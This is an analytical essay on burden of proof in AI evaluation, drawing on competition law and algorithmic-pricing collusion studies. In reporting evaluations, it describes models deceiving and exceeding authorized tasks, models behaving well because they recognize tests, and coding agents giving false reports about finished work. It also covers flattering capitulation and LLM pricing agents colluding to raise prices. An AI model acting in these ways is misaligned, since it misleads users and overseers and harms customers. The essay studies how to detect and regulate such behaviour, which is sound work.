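AI evaluation has no settled rule about who must prove what, but some recent practice puts at least part of the burden on developers. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to consider a model's propensities as a source of risk, including tendencies to deceive, seek power, resist changes to its goals and disregard the law.

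Under the code, developers agree to run up-to-date evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, "affordances" (such as the tools and access it has) "and/or" effects. The "and/or" gives developers considerable freedom, because it does not clearly require them to test propensity for every risk. The code also lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must define the risk levels by capability and may add propensity.

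The code is stricter about justification. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. A developer that has not signed the code must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. In both cases the developer must argue first, much as a dominant firm does when it defends an exclusive contract.

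A safety case is a more complete version of such an argument. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) suggests several arguments that a developer might make about an AI system. One is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer could argue that controls would prevent it from doing so. If the controls might fail, the developer could still argue that the system is trustworthy enough not to try.

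An airline could make a small safety case for the claim that its customer-service agent will not tell customers about refunds that do not exist. It could show that separate software blocks any message about a refund until the payment appears in the database, and that the software withstood thousands of attempts to get around it. The airline would not need to prove anything about the agent's honesty. But the case would no longer hold if somebody connected the agent to a second messaging system without the block.

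According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, although the company still decides whether they have met it.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning that they might act on goals their developers did not intend. METR, an outside reviewer, assessed this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was right, but it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently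 ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Whether Anthropic passed depends on the standard of proof. METR's best guess suggests that it passed if it only had to show that low risk was more likely than not, but it failed if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic made the claim and supplied the evidence, so it carried the evidentiary burden. Who carried the legal burden is less clear, because no rule specified what would happen if the evidence fell short. METR agreed because capability was limited, and that argument becomes weaker with each more capable model, so the result may not hold for later ones.

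OpenAI applied a stricter standard to GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped the model's planned October 2026 release, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

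GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet a standard before release, and those who wanted to release it bore the risk that it would fail. Nobody had to show that the model had harmed a customer. In this respect, the decision resembled a finding by object. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and outsiders could not easily check whether the standard was too strict or too lenient. The company did give up a planned product, which is some evidence that the standard constrained it.

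### The difficulty of proving an absence

The best reason to put the burden on developers is that they have most of the evidence. They know how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what their monitors found, and they hold the records of real conversations. Akman and colleagues make a similar argument for presumptions against dominant firms, which have more reason to disclose documents if silence will count against them. The Commission also cites access to evidence as one reason a dominant firm must prove any justification for its conduct.

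But a developer cannot prove that a model will never do harm, because even millions of harmless runs do not rule out rare failures. Proving the absence of a disposition is even harder, since a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. A rule requiring such proof would in effect create an irrebuttable presumption, a concern Akman and colleagues raised about the draft guidelines.

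Developers can more reasonably be asked to show that their tests would have found a problem. Suppose half the models of some kind are harmful, and a test clears 80% of the harmless ones and 30% of the harmful ones. A model that passes has a 27% chance of being harmful. If the test cleared only 1% of the harmful ones, the chance would be about 1.2%. METR's doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk is therefore a serious criticism, even though METR agreed with the conclusion. A developer could answer it by deliberately training some models to misbehave and checking whether the test catches them. This would not settle the matter, because a tendency that arises by accident may be harder to detect than one trained in deliberately.

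Developers can also choose which evidence to present. If a harmful model has a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 76% chance of passing at least one. A developer that ran all four and reported only the passes could make such a model look safe without stating anything false. The burden of producing evidence must therefore include a duty to disclose failed tests, and someone outside the company needs enough access to check that the developer has disclosed them.

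The treatment of exclusive dealing suggests a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof. The evaluator would first prove a specific fact that justifies concern, such as that the model deceives users in realistic tests. This would preserve the requirement of positive evidence of danger. The developer would then have to respond on grounds stated in advance. It might show that some difference between the test and real use caused the deception, that a safeguard blocks it, or that it was much rarer in a limited, carefully monitored release than the test results predicted. Even if the developer rebutted the presumption of danger, the evaluator could still investigate the model fully.

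There must also be a rule for who loses if doubt remains. In *Intel*, the firm got the benefit of the doubt because the Commission wanted to punish it, and the same rule should probably apply if a regulator wants to fine a developer. Delaying a model's release is different because it involves no accusation. If a model might help to cause a catastrophe, it seems right to let remaining doubt count against the developer once an evaluator has shown a specific danger. For a customer-service agent whose worst likely mistake is a false message about a refund, doubt should count against the evaluator, and the airline can compensate the customer if the evaluator was wrong to clear the agent.

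## Pricing algorithms, where both kinds of test exist

Many firms now let software set their prices, so competition authorities face the same choice as AI evaluators. An investigator can test whether a pricing program tends to keep prices high, or can examine the prices it charged. Economists and computer scientists have developed versions of both tests.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

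Suppose two shops sell the same product to ten customers a day, and each unit costs a shop 4. If they charge the same price, each sells five units. If one charges less, it sells nine and the other sells one. When both charge 10, each earns (10 − 4) × 5 = 30 a day. A shop that cuts its price to 9 earns (9 − 4) × 9 = 45, so it earns more on any single day by cutting. The other shop then has a reason to go lower. If prices are whole numbers, they stop falling at 6, where each shop earns 10 and a further cut would bring in only 9. Economists call this the competitive price, because neither shop could earn more that day by changing its own price.

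The calculation changes if the shops compete every day and each expects the other to answer a cut with a price war. Let δ be the weight a shop gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price at 10 is at least as good as cutting it once and then earning 10 a day forever if:

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 45 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

This is true if δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Two fairly patient shops can therefore keep the price at 10 without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

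A program can learn the same restraint by trial and error. Q-learning, an older machine-learning method, keeps a score for every price in every situation, such as each pair of prices the two shops might have charged last time. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it chose:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p is the price, α sets how fast scores change, and the last term is the best score available in the next situation, s′. If price cuts tend to lead to situations in which the rival also charges a low price, that term shrinks and the score for cutting falls, even if the program was given no information about price wars.

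*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) made this possibility hard to dismiss. In its simulated markets, Q-learning sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

Q-learning is too slow for most real shops, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, treated their Q-learning sellers as fully trained only when the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one price a day, that would take 274 years. Other learning methods often end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven of them in every combination,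 in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One method, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after ten million rounds.

Competition law usually requires some form of agreement, so it has trouble with tacit collusion. Two shops that watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own have not coordinated in the sense that Article 101 requires. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the same gap in US law, where a finding of collusion requires overt communication. The agreement requirement is sensible because a shop can't avoid noticing its rival's prices, and a rule against taking them into account would be almost impossible to obey.

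Software makes the gap more serious. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that programs can learn collusive pricing without their owners knowing.

### Gasoline stations in Germany

Evidence that real customers pay more comes from German gasoline stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had a list of the stations that used it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived.

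Stations that adopt such software may differ from those that do not. For example, a station might buy it because its local market is changing, and that change might raise its margins even without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so it is less likely to be reacting to conditions at any one of them.

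In the 2020 working paper, Assad reports that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28% if both did. A margin of 10 cents a liter would rise to 12.8 cents.

The pattern is more informative than the size of the increase. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, and it apparently did not. The results fit tacit collusion well, but they do not show what the programs did to bring it about. They also depend on the assumption that headquarters did not adopt the software at the same time as some other change that raised margins only where stations competed. Even exactly correct estimates would not prove an illegal agreement.

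### Language models as sellers

Language models remove the obstacle of long training, because a firm can give one a few instructions and start using it the same day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. In the paper's experiment, two sellers that used language models to set prices competed with each other. In each round, each model received the latest 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

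The original experiments used GPT-4 in 42 runs of 300 rounds. In half the runs, the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while in the other half they said that a seller usually sells more by undercutting its competitor. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Models given the first version answered yes all 20 times the team asked whether a lower price would usually sell more, so the difference did not come from ignorance of that fact.

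In February 2026 the team repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Customers therefore paid about 22% more than they would have under competition.

Fish and colleagues also tried to find out why prices stayed high. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set a price again. The new prices were substantially higher. This is better evidence than the model's own explanations because it shows that such notes affect the price.

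Keppo and colleagues studied whether sellers still keep prices high when they differ from each other. Sellers were either "patient", instructed to give weight to future profits, or "short-sighted", instructed to maximize immediate profit. In another test, both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | GPT-5-mini |
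|---|---|---|
| Two patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient, unequal data | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. The DeepSeek results support this, as does the finding that five patient sellers charged only 3% above the competitive level. But three patient sellers charged 36% above that level, which was more than two did. The GPT-5-mini results are also less reassuring, since mismatched GPT-5-mini pairs charged more, relative to the competitive level, than matched DeepSeek pairs. Each GPT-5-mini pairing was run only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

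A simple instruction to avoid collusion cut the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. But firms have little reason to give that instruction, and an authority may be unable to check whether they gave it. Vaguer instructions may also fail. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction.

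Bichler and colleagues show that much also depends on how a firm connects the model to its market. Some of their sellers saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and chose a price every round. When two of these sellers competed, they kept prices high even though the cheaper one would have won every customer. Other sellers saw only summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, for the next 25 rounds. When two of these competed, they soon reached competitive prices.

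The team changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered, using a market with two differing products. Prices stayed high when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices the most, although results varied widely between runs. An authority that examined only the model and its instructions could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues made the same argument about testing models in general.

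### What existing law can reach

Authorities can rely on existing law if competitors share information through the same software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which provides pricing software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Attorney General Merrick Garland, quoted by Hartline and colleagues, said that using software this way "does not immunize this scheme from Sherman Act liability". The case concerned a familiar kind of conduct and did not require proof that a program had taught itself to collude.

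Keppo and colleagues think their experiment supports the theory behind the case, because unequal access to data lowered prices. The support is indirect, since the experiment withheld a rival's past prices, which are often public, while the Justice Department's allegation concerned confidential information. Limiting access to data also may not be enough if sellers like GPT-5-mini can still charge 42% above the competitive level when access is unequal.

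San Francisco went further in 2024 and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues describe this as a per se rule against all algorithmic pricing of rentals, and object that it also excludes programs that would make the market more competitive. Whether the ban is still worthwhile depends on how many rent-setting programs are harmful, and the experiments with language models suggest that this number could change with a few lines of instructions.

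US officials have also warned firms not to blame their software. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that a court could treat features of a program, such as how it pursues goals and what safeguards it has, as evidence of what the people responsible for it intended or neglected. This could help when a firm chose a dangerous design, but less so when every firm gave its program reasonable instructions.

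EU law offers another route through Article 102, which does not require an agreement. According to the European Commission's 2026 guidelines, several firms can hold a dominant position together, even without formal links, if the market lets them follow a common policy. The authority has to consider whether the firms could reach a common understanding, observe one another's conduct and deter one another from deviating, and whether outside competitors or customers could undermine the arrangement. The Commission thinks algorithms can make it easier for firms to coordinate and observe one another. It says authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but that growing use of algorithms may lead to more such findings.

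A credible means of retaliation is enough for deterrence. The authority does not have to prove that any firm retaliated or threatened to. Even the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough. In the example of the two shops, a shop may never cut its price if it expects the cut to bring the price down to 6.

This rule is sensible because when a threat of retaliation works, no price war occurs. An authority that required proof of actual retaliation would miss the most stable arrangements. Authorities therefore have to rely on evidence of what the firms would do, which resembles an evaluator's evidence about a model's disposition. Besides joint dominance, the authority would still have to prove an abuse, such as excessive prices or conduct that excluded a competitor.

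### Testing the program

An authority can run a pricing program to find out directly whether it would retaliate. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that competition law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, even if the firms using them never communicated. According to Hartline and colleagues, he discussed two ways to find those properties. Investigators could read a program's code, or they could run a disposition test, giving the program artificial data to see how it responds.

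For example, investigators could give a program a record in which both shops charged 10 until the rival cut its price to 9. If the program expected the rival to stay at 9 and wanted to maximize that day's profit, it would charge 8 and earn 36. If it charged 6, it would earn only 18. A single price of 6 would prove little, since the program may have predicted further cuts. But if it kept charging 6 for several rounds while the rival stayed at 9, and then returned to 10, the pattern would look very much like the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed.

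A test for punishment could still miss a harmful program. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after each round in which it made a sale and lowered it one step after each round in which it did not. From the third round, the model charged the same price as the program. Because the two shared the customers, the program made a sale every time and kept raising its price, and both reached the highest permitted price by round 21. This was a single run, but it shows how two sellers can reach high prices without either punishing the other, so investigators who tested each one separately might clear both.

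According to Gal and Padilla, the US Federal Trade Commission has made a related allegation that Amazon used an algorithm to predict which competing shops would follow a price increase, and earned more than a billion dollars in excess profits by doing so. If that is right, an investigator who studied only the competitors' programs would have found nothing worse than price matching.

Language models are harder to test than older programs because investigators can learn little from their code about how they will set prices, and not much more by asking them. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it said no. The same team had already seen GPT-4 keep prices high. Investigators would therefore need to run the model with the firm's own instructions, data and memory, against realistic competitors, and repeat the test if the firm changed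 any of these.

The test's main advantage is that an authority can use it before anyone has paid a higher price. But the authority would have to choose the prohibited properties carefully, because banning every program that lowers its price after a rival does would ban ordinary competition.

### Auditing the prices

Hartline and colleagues propose examining a seller's record of prices and sales instead of its program. The auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by replacing its prices with others while everything else stayed the same. Computer scientists call this amount regret. A seller that is competing should cut its price when doing so is profitable. If it keeps passing up these opportunities, its regret is high and it fails the audit.

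A shop with a unit cost of 4 that charges 10 and sells five units earns 30. At 9 it would have sold nine units and earned 45, so its regret is 15. If both shops charge 6, neither could have earned more with a different price, so both have zero regret and pass.

The auditor calculates the regret separately for each price the seller used and adds up the results:

R = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ wₜ(p)[(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

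Here T is the number of rounds, c is the cost, wₜ(p) is the probability that the seller charged p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the number of units it would sell at that price. For each price p, the auditor looks for the replacement q that would have added the most profit.

A simpler audit would look for one price to replace all the others, but sellers could evade it. Suppose both shops charge 10 on one day in four and 6 on the other three. If one of them charged 9 every day, it would gain 15 on the expensive day and lose 5 on each of the others, for no overall gain. No other single price does better, so the shop would pass the simpler audit. Hartline and colleagues' audit considers each price separately. By that test, the shop should have charged 9 instead of 10 on the expensive days and kept charging 6 on the others. Its regret is 15/4, or 3.75 a day.

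The auditor also has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. If the seller's program varies the price at random, the record contains useful evidence. For prices the program never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the record allows. A shop that never charged less than 10 might have sold to all ten customers at 9, so the auditor would put the gain from that cut at 20 instead of 15. Missing evidence therefore counts against the seller. Hartline and colleagues defend this on the ground that sellers should bear the burden of proof from the start and have to show that they are competing.

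The audit has an important weakness: the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If the shop claims that each unit costs it 8, its calculated profit is 10 at a price of 10 and only 9 at a price of 9, so it appears to have no reason to cut its price and passes. Any claimed cost of 7.75 or more would also let it pass.

The problem can arise even if nobody lies. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor had to allow for a cost of 0.3. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the market.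 They also suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to record the costs their customers enter.

The audit can also fail a seller that is merely bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing programs are easy to get, so a firm has no sound business reason to use a poor one. This reply is reasonable for a large online retailer but less convincing for a small shop. However, the audit needs so much data that it best suits busy online markets anyway.

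### Choosing the evidence and the strictness of the rule

Hartline and colleagues say their audit assesses what happened, not what the program is like. They imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. An investigator testing dispositions would probably object to the collusive program even if the seller never used it.

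One might expect a rule based on outcomes to resemble the rule of reason. But Hartline and colleagues classify their audit as a per se rule, because it has a fixed pass mark and a seller that fails has broken the law. They sort eight possible regulations into per se rules and rule-of-reason approaches. Six of them form pairs that use the same kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Per se rule | Rule of reason |
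|---|---|---|
| The program's code | The seller must prove that the code meets a formal standard | Experts judge the code in its market |
| Test runs | Every program faces the same test procedure and pass mark | Investigators choose tests to suit the market |
| Actual prices and sales | The seller must pass the data audit | Investigators combine the audit with a study of reasonable costs |

The other two are per se rules. One is an outright ban like San Francisco's, which requires no evidence about how a particular program behaves. The other would require sellers to attach a second program that keeps the first one's regret low.

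The table shows that the kind of evidence and the strictness of the rule are separate choices. The distinction between object and effect can hide this, because courts usually make both choices at once. But an authority can apply a strict rule to outcomes and can consider context when it judges a disposition.

The best kind of evidence depends on what investigators can observe and when, while how strict the rule should be depends on the harm mistakes cause and the time and money inquiries take. If nearly every seller that fails the audit is colluding, a fixed pass mark is easy to apply and fairly safe. If many of them have high costs instead, it is better to presume collusion from a failed audit and let the seller rebut that with its cost records.

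AI evaluators have the same freedom. An airline could adopt a strict rule based on what a customer-service agent does in use, withdrawing any agent that wrongly confirms more than one refund in 10,000 real conversations, whether or not customers lost money. The airline could also test the agent in invented conversations before release and treat a failure as a reason to look more closely at how it plans to use the agent.

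## Which AI behaviors could be judged by their nature

If an airline withdraws an AI agent for wrongly confirming refunds, whether or not customers lost money, it is judging that behavior by its nature. Two bans in the EU's AI Act use words very like "object or effect", but both also require likely harm, so neither is a legal model for judging behavior by its nature alone.

### "Objective" and "effect" in the AI Act

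The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply to systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

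The wording suggests that an authority could prove a manipulative objective and stop there, as it can with a cartel. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* rule this out. They set four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses one of the listed techniques or exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.
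- It does so with the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same conditions for Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's guidelines follow the text of the Act closely on this point, but they are not binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

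Proving an objective therefore spares an authority only from proving that the system distorts behavior. This saves little work, because the authority can prove that effect by showing that the technique is capable of distorting behavior. The authority must still prove likely harm by explaining how distorted decisions would lead to it, and in doing so it will usually show the effect as well. Under Article 101, by contrast, a finding of object spares the authority from proving harm, which is normally the hardest part of the case.

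One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It is designed to change behavior without users noticing, but the Commission considers it lawful because some temporary discomfort is not significant harm. In another example, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, even though the provider meant well.

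Competition law and the AI Act also treat intention differently. Under Article 101, intention is neither necessary nor sufficient to find that an agreement has an anticompetitive object. The European Commission calls an intent to distort behavior a "sufficient" condition for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. This can only mean that intent satisfies the requirement of an objective or effect, since the ban's other conditions still apply. The Commission adds that the system itself may have the objective, even if no person intended it. Evaluators who relied on that would first have to decide what counts as a model's objective.

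In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which left these two bans unchanged and added two that come much closer to the object category. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They take effect on December 2, 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). Neither new ban requires proof of harm in the particular case.

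A provider breaks the new rules if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An investigator could establish much of this by running the system repeatedly, as an evaluator does when testing a disposition. The European Union says the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, so a provider does not break them by developing that capability alone.

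| Rule | What the authority has to prove | Likely harm in the particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 101, by object | An agreement whose content, context and aims reveal sufficient harm to competition | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | A listed technique or exploited vulnerability, with the objective or effect of distorting behavior | Required |
| AI Act, bans added in 2026 (on providers) | Prohibited material as the system's purpose, or as a reproducible outcome without adequate safeguards | Not required |

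### Four conditions for AI behaviors

No law sets out when evaluators may condemn a type of AI behavior without measuring its harm, but the competition cases and the formula for comparing a ban with an inquiry suggest four conditions.

A behavior can be judged by its nature only if an evaluator can recognize it from what the model did and the context. If the evaluator can see the problem only after working out how people would respond, *Cartes Bancaires* suggests judging the behavior by its effects.

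There must also be solid experience of harm from the behavior or, as in *Lundbeck*, a causal argument strong enough to take its place.

A behavior can be judged by its nature only if it rarely brings benefits. In the formula, F is the loss from condemning something harmless. If a behavior is useless, F is close to zero, and a ban does little damage even if most instances of the behavior are harmless. This argument applies only to banning the behavior. F is much larger for withholding the model, because that also deprives people of everything the model does well. Similarly, a court can end a price-fixing agreement between cement makers without closing their plants.

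Finally, waiting for measurements must be risky, either because the harm is severe or irreversible, or because the behavior conceals the harm. This condition is not enough by itself, since being hard to study does not make a behavior harmful.

If all four conditions hold, evaluators can ban the behavior, meaning they count every instance as a failure even if nobody was hurt. A presumption is better for a behavior that evaluators can recognize and that is usually harmful but sometimes harmless or useful. If they cannot reliably recognize a behavior, or have little reason to expect harm from it, they need to study its outcomes. In every case, they must still show that the model behaves this way in use, because the conditions only concern whether the behavior leads to harm.

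The AI Act's bans fit this scheme fairly well. Investigators can recognize an intimate image of an identifiable person and check for consent. Without consent, such images are well known to harm the people they show, have very few legitimate uses, and can spread long before anyone measures the harm. Manipulative techniques have more good uses. Besides the chatbot for smokers, the Commission mentions security training that sends employees fake phishing messages. That may be why legislators made likely harm a condition of the ban on manipulation but not of the ban on the images.

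### False reports about finished work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. An agent that writes "I ran the tests" without running them makes a false claim. If it writes "the tests pass" without checking, its claim is unsupported, even if the tests would have passed. An evaluator can recognize both by comparing the report with a record of what the agent did.

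There is also a strong causal argument that false reports do harm. Developers who hand a task to an agent often do not follow each step and instead use its report to decide what to check. A false report can therefore lead them to skip the check that would have caught the mistake. An agent that resumes the work later may also rely on the report and build on the error. The defects that agents missed in the experiment with unopened files support this argument.

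The cases collected in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* are limited evidence of how much harm false reports do, because the study started from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. That method misses false claims that nobody noticed, which may well do the most damage. An agent inclined to agree with its user might also confess to something it had not done, so evaluators should check admissions against the record too.

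False reports have almost no legitimate use, and using agents does not inevitably produce them. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model given impossible coding tasks hid none of its failures in 36 runs, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The harm from waiting varies more. Many false reports are only a nuisance, but serious ones can stay hidden for a long time because the people who believe them do not complain. Because false reports are useless, banning them is reasonable even if most are harmless.

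Evaluators should ban explicit false claims that work has been completed. A developer could rebut an alleged violation by showing that the record was incomplete, that a faulty tool had told the agent an upload succeeded, or that the user had asked for an invented report, but not by showing that nobody lost money. How many violations should lead to withdrawing the model is a separate decision that depends on the stakes. One false confirmation in 10,000 may be tolerable for airline refunds but not for hospital prescriptions.

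A presumption against the agent is better for unsupported claims and for silence about skipped work. An agent that does not mention ten unopened files misleads a user who asked for a full review, but perhaps not a user who asked for a quick look. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent had other good grounds for its claim, or that the user's screen listed the unopened files.

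### Flattery

Flattery is harder to recognize because praise is flattery only if it is undeserved. If a model calls a business plan excellent, an evaluator has to assess the plan to tell whether the model is flattering the user.

The evidence of harm is also mixed, because trial results depended heavily on what researchers compared the flattering chatbot with. Some encouragement is probably good for people. But waiting for clearer evidence has a drawback, since users tend to like flattery and are unlikely to report it as a problem.

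Flattery as a whole therefore calls for an outcome study, in which the evaluator has to prove harm rather than presume it. The classification could change if trials comparing flattering chatbots with neutral ones over many months found lasting harm in most settings.

EU regulators have also been cautious. The European Commission accepts AI companions with an appealing, human-like design as long as they are not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. It also says that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the effects on individuals are "material and significant". The small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured would probably not qualify, even if it affected millions of people. In its first review of the banned list, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission noted that the most harmful companion and mental-health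 chatbots may already be illegal. For the others, the Commission decided to monitor developments and collect more evidence.

Abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, without any new argument or evidence, is a form of flattery that deserves a presumption of harm. Suppose a model correctly warns a user not to combine two medicines, the user calls the warning silly, and the model withdraws it. An evaluator can recognize this behavior from the conversation and the medical facts, and it is hard to see how it helps anyone. But a complete ban would be too strict, because giving way about a film's release year does little harm.

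The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that the first answer was doubtful, that the user had added relevant information, or that a pharmacist checks every order before the user gets the medicine. Models probably differ enough for such a rule to matter. Petrova and Burden test whether models give way to social pressure, among other behaviors, and the models' pass rates across all scenarios ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%. These test results combine all the behaviors and don't measure how often models give way to social pressure in actual use.

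OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update without first studying whether it harmed users, because it could restore an earlier version and users would have lost little if the update had been harmless. A developer without an earlier version to restore would have more reason to measure the harm first.

### Taking risks with a user's money

Suppose an agent manages €10,000 for a user and puts it all into an investment with a 60% chance of gaining 50% and a 40% chance of losing 40%. The average result is €11,400. This could be a good choice for someone who will not need the money for 20 years, but it is a bad one for someone who owes €8,000 in tax next month, because there is a 40% chance that only €6,000 will be left. An evaluator who looked only at the trade could not tell whether it was a good choice for the user.

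Information about the user would help, but evaluators would still have no general reason to call risk-taking harmful, because it often brings benefits and avoiding all risk can also do harm. While evaluators wait for measurements, an agent could lose someone's savings in an afternoon, but a developer can reduce the possible loss by limiting how much money the agent controls at first.

The tests developed so far use invented choices. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define risk aversion relative to expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. By that standard, the investment is better for both users than leaving the money in the bank. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* bases its questions on high-risk settings such as financial advice. Each question is designed to detect either too much caution or too little, so a test needs both kinds to measure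 how cautious a model is. These tests may show that a model is unusually reckless, but they do not measure what happens to anyone's savings.

Risk-taking therefore needs an outcome study, and the evaluator has the burden of proving harm. The study could randomly assign users to different agents and record how many end up with less than they said they needed. Average profit would be misleading. If 1,000 users made separate investments like the one above, they would gain €1,400 each on average, but about 400 would be left with €6,000. If the agent put everyone into the same asset, there would be a 60% chance that every user gained, and a reckless agent would look excellent after one good year.

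If an agent left users short of money far more often than a reasonable alternative did, evaluators could presume that later versions are harmful too. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that the new version checks what users need before it invests.

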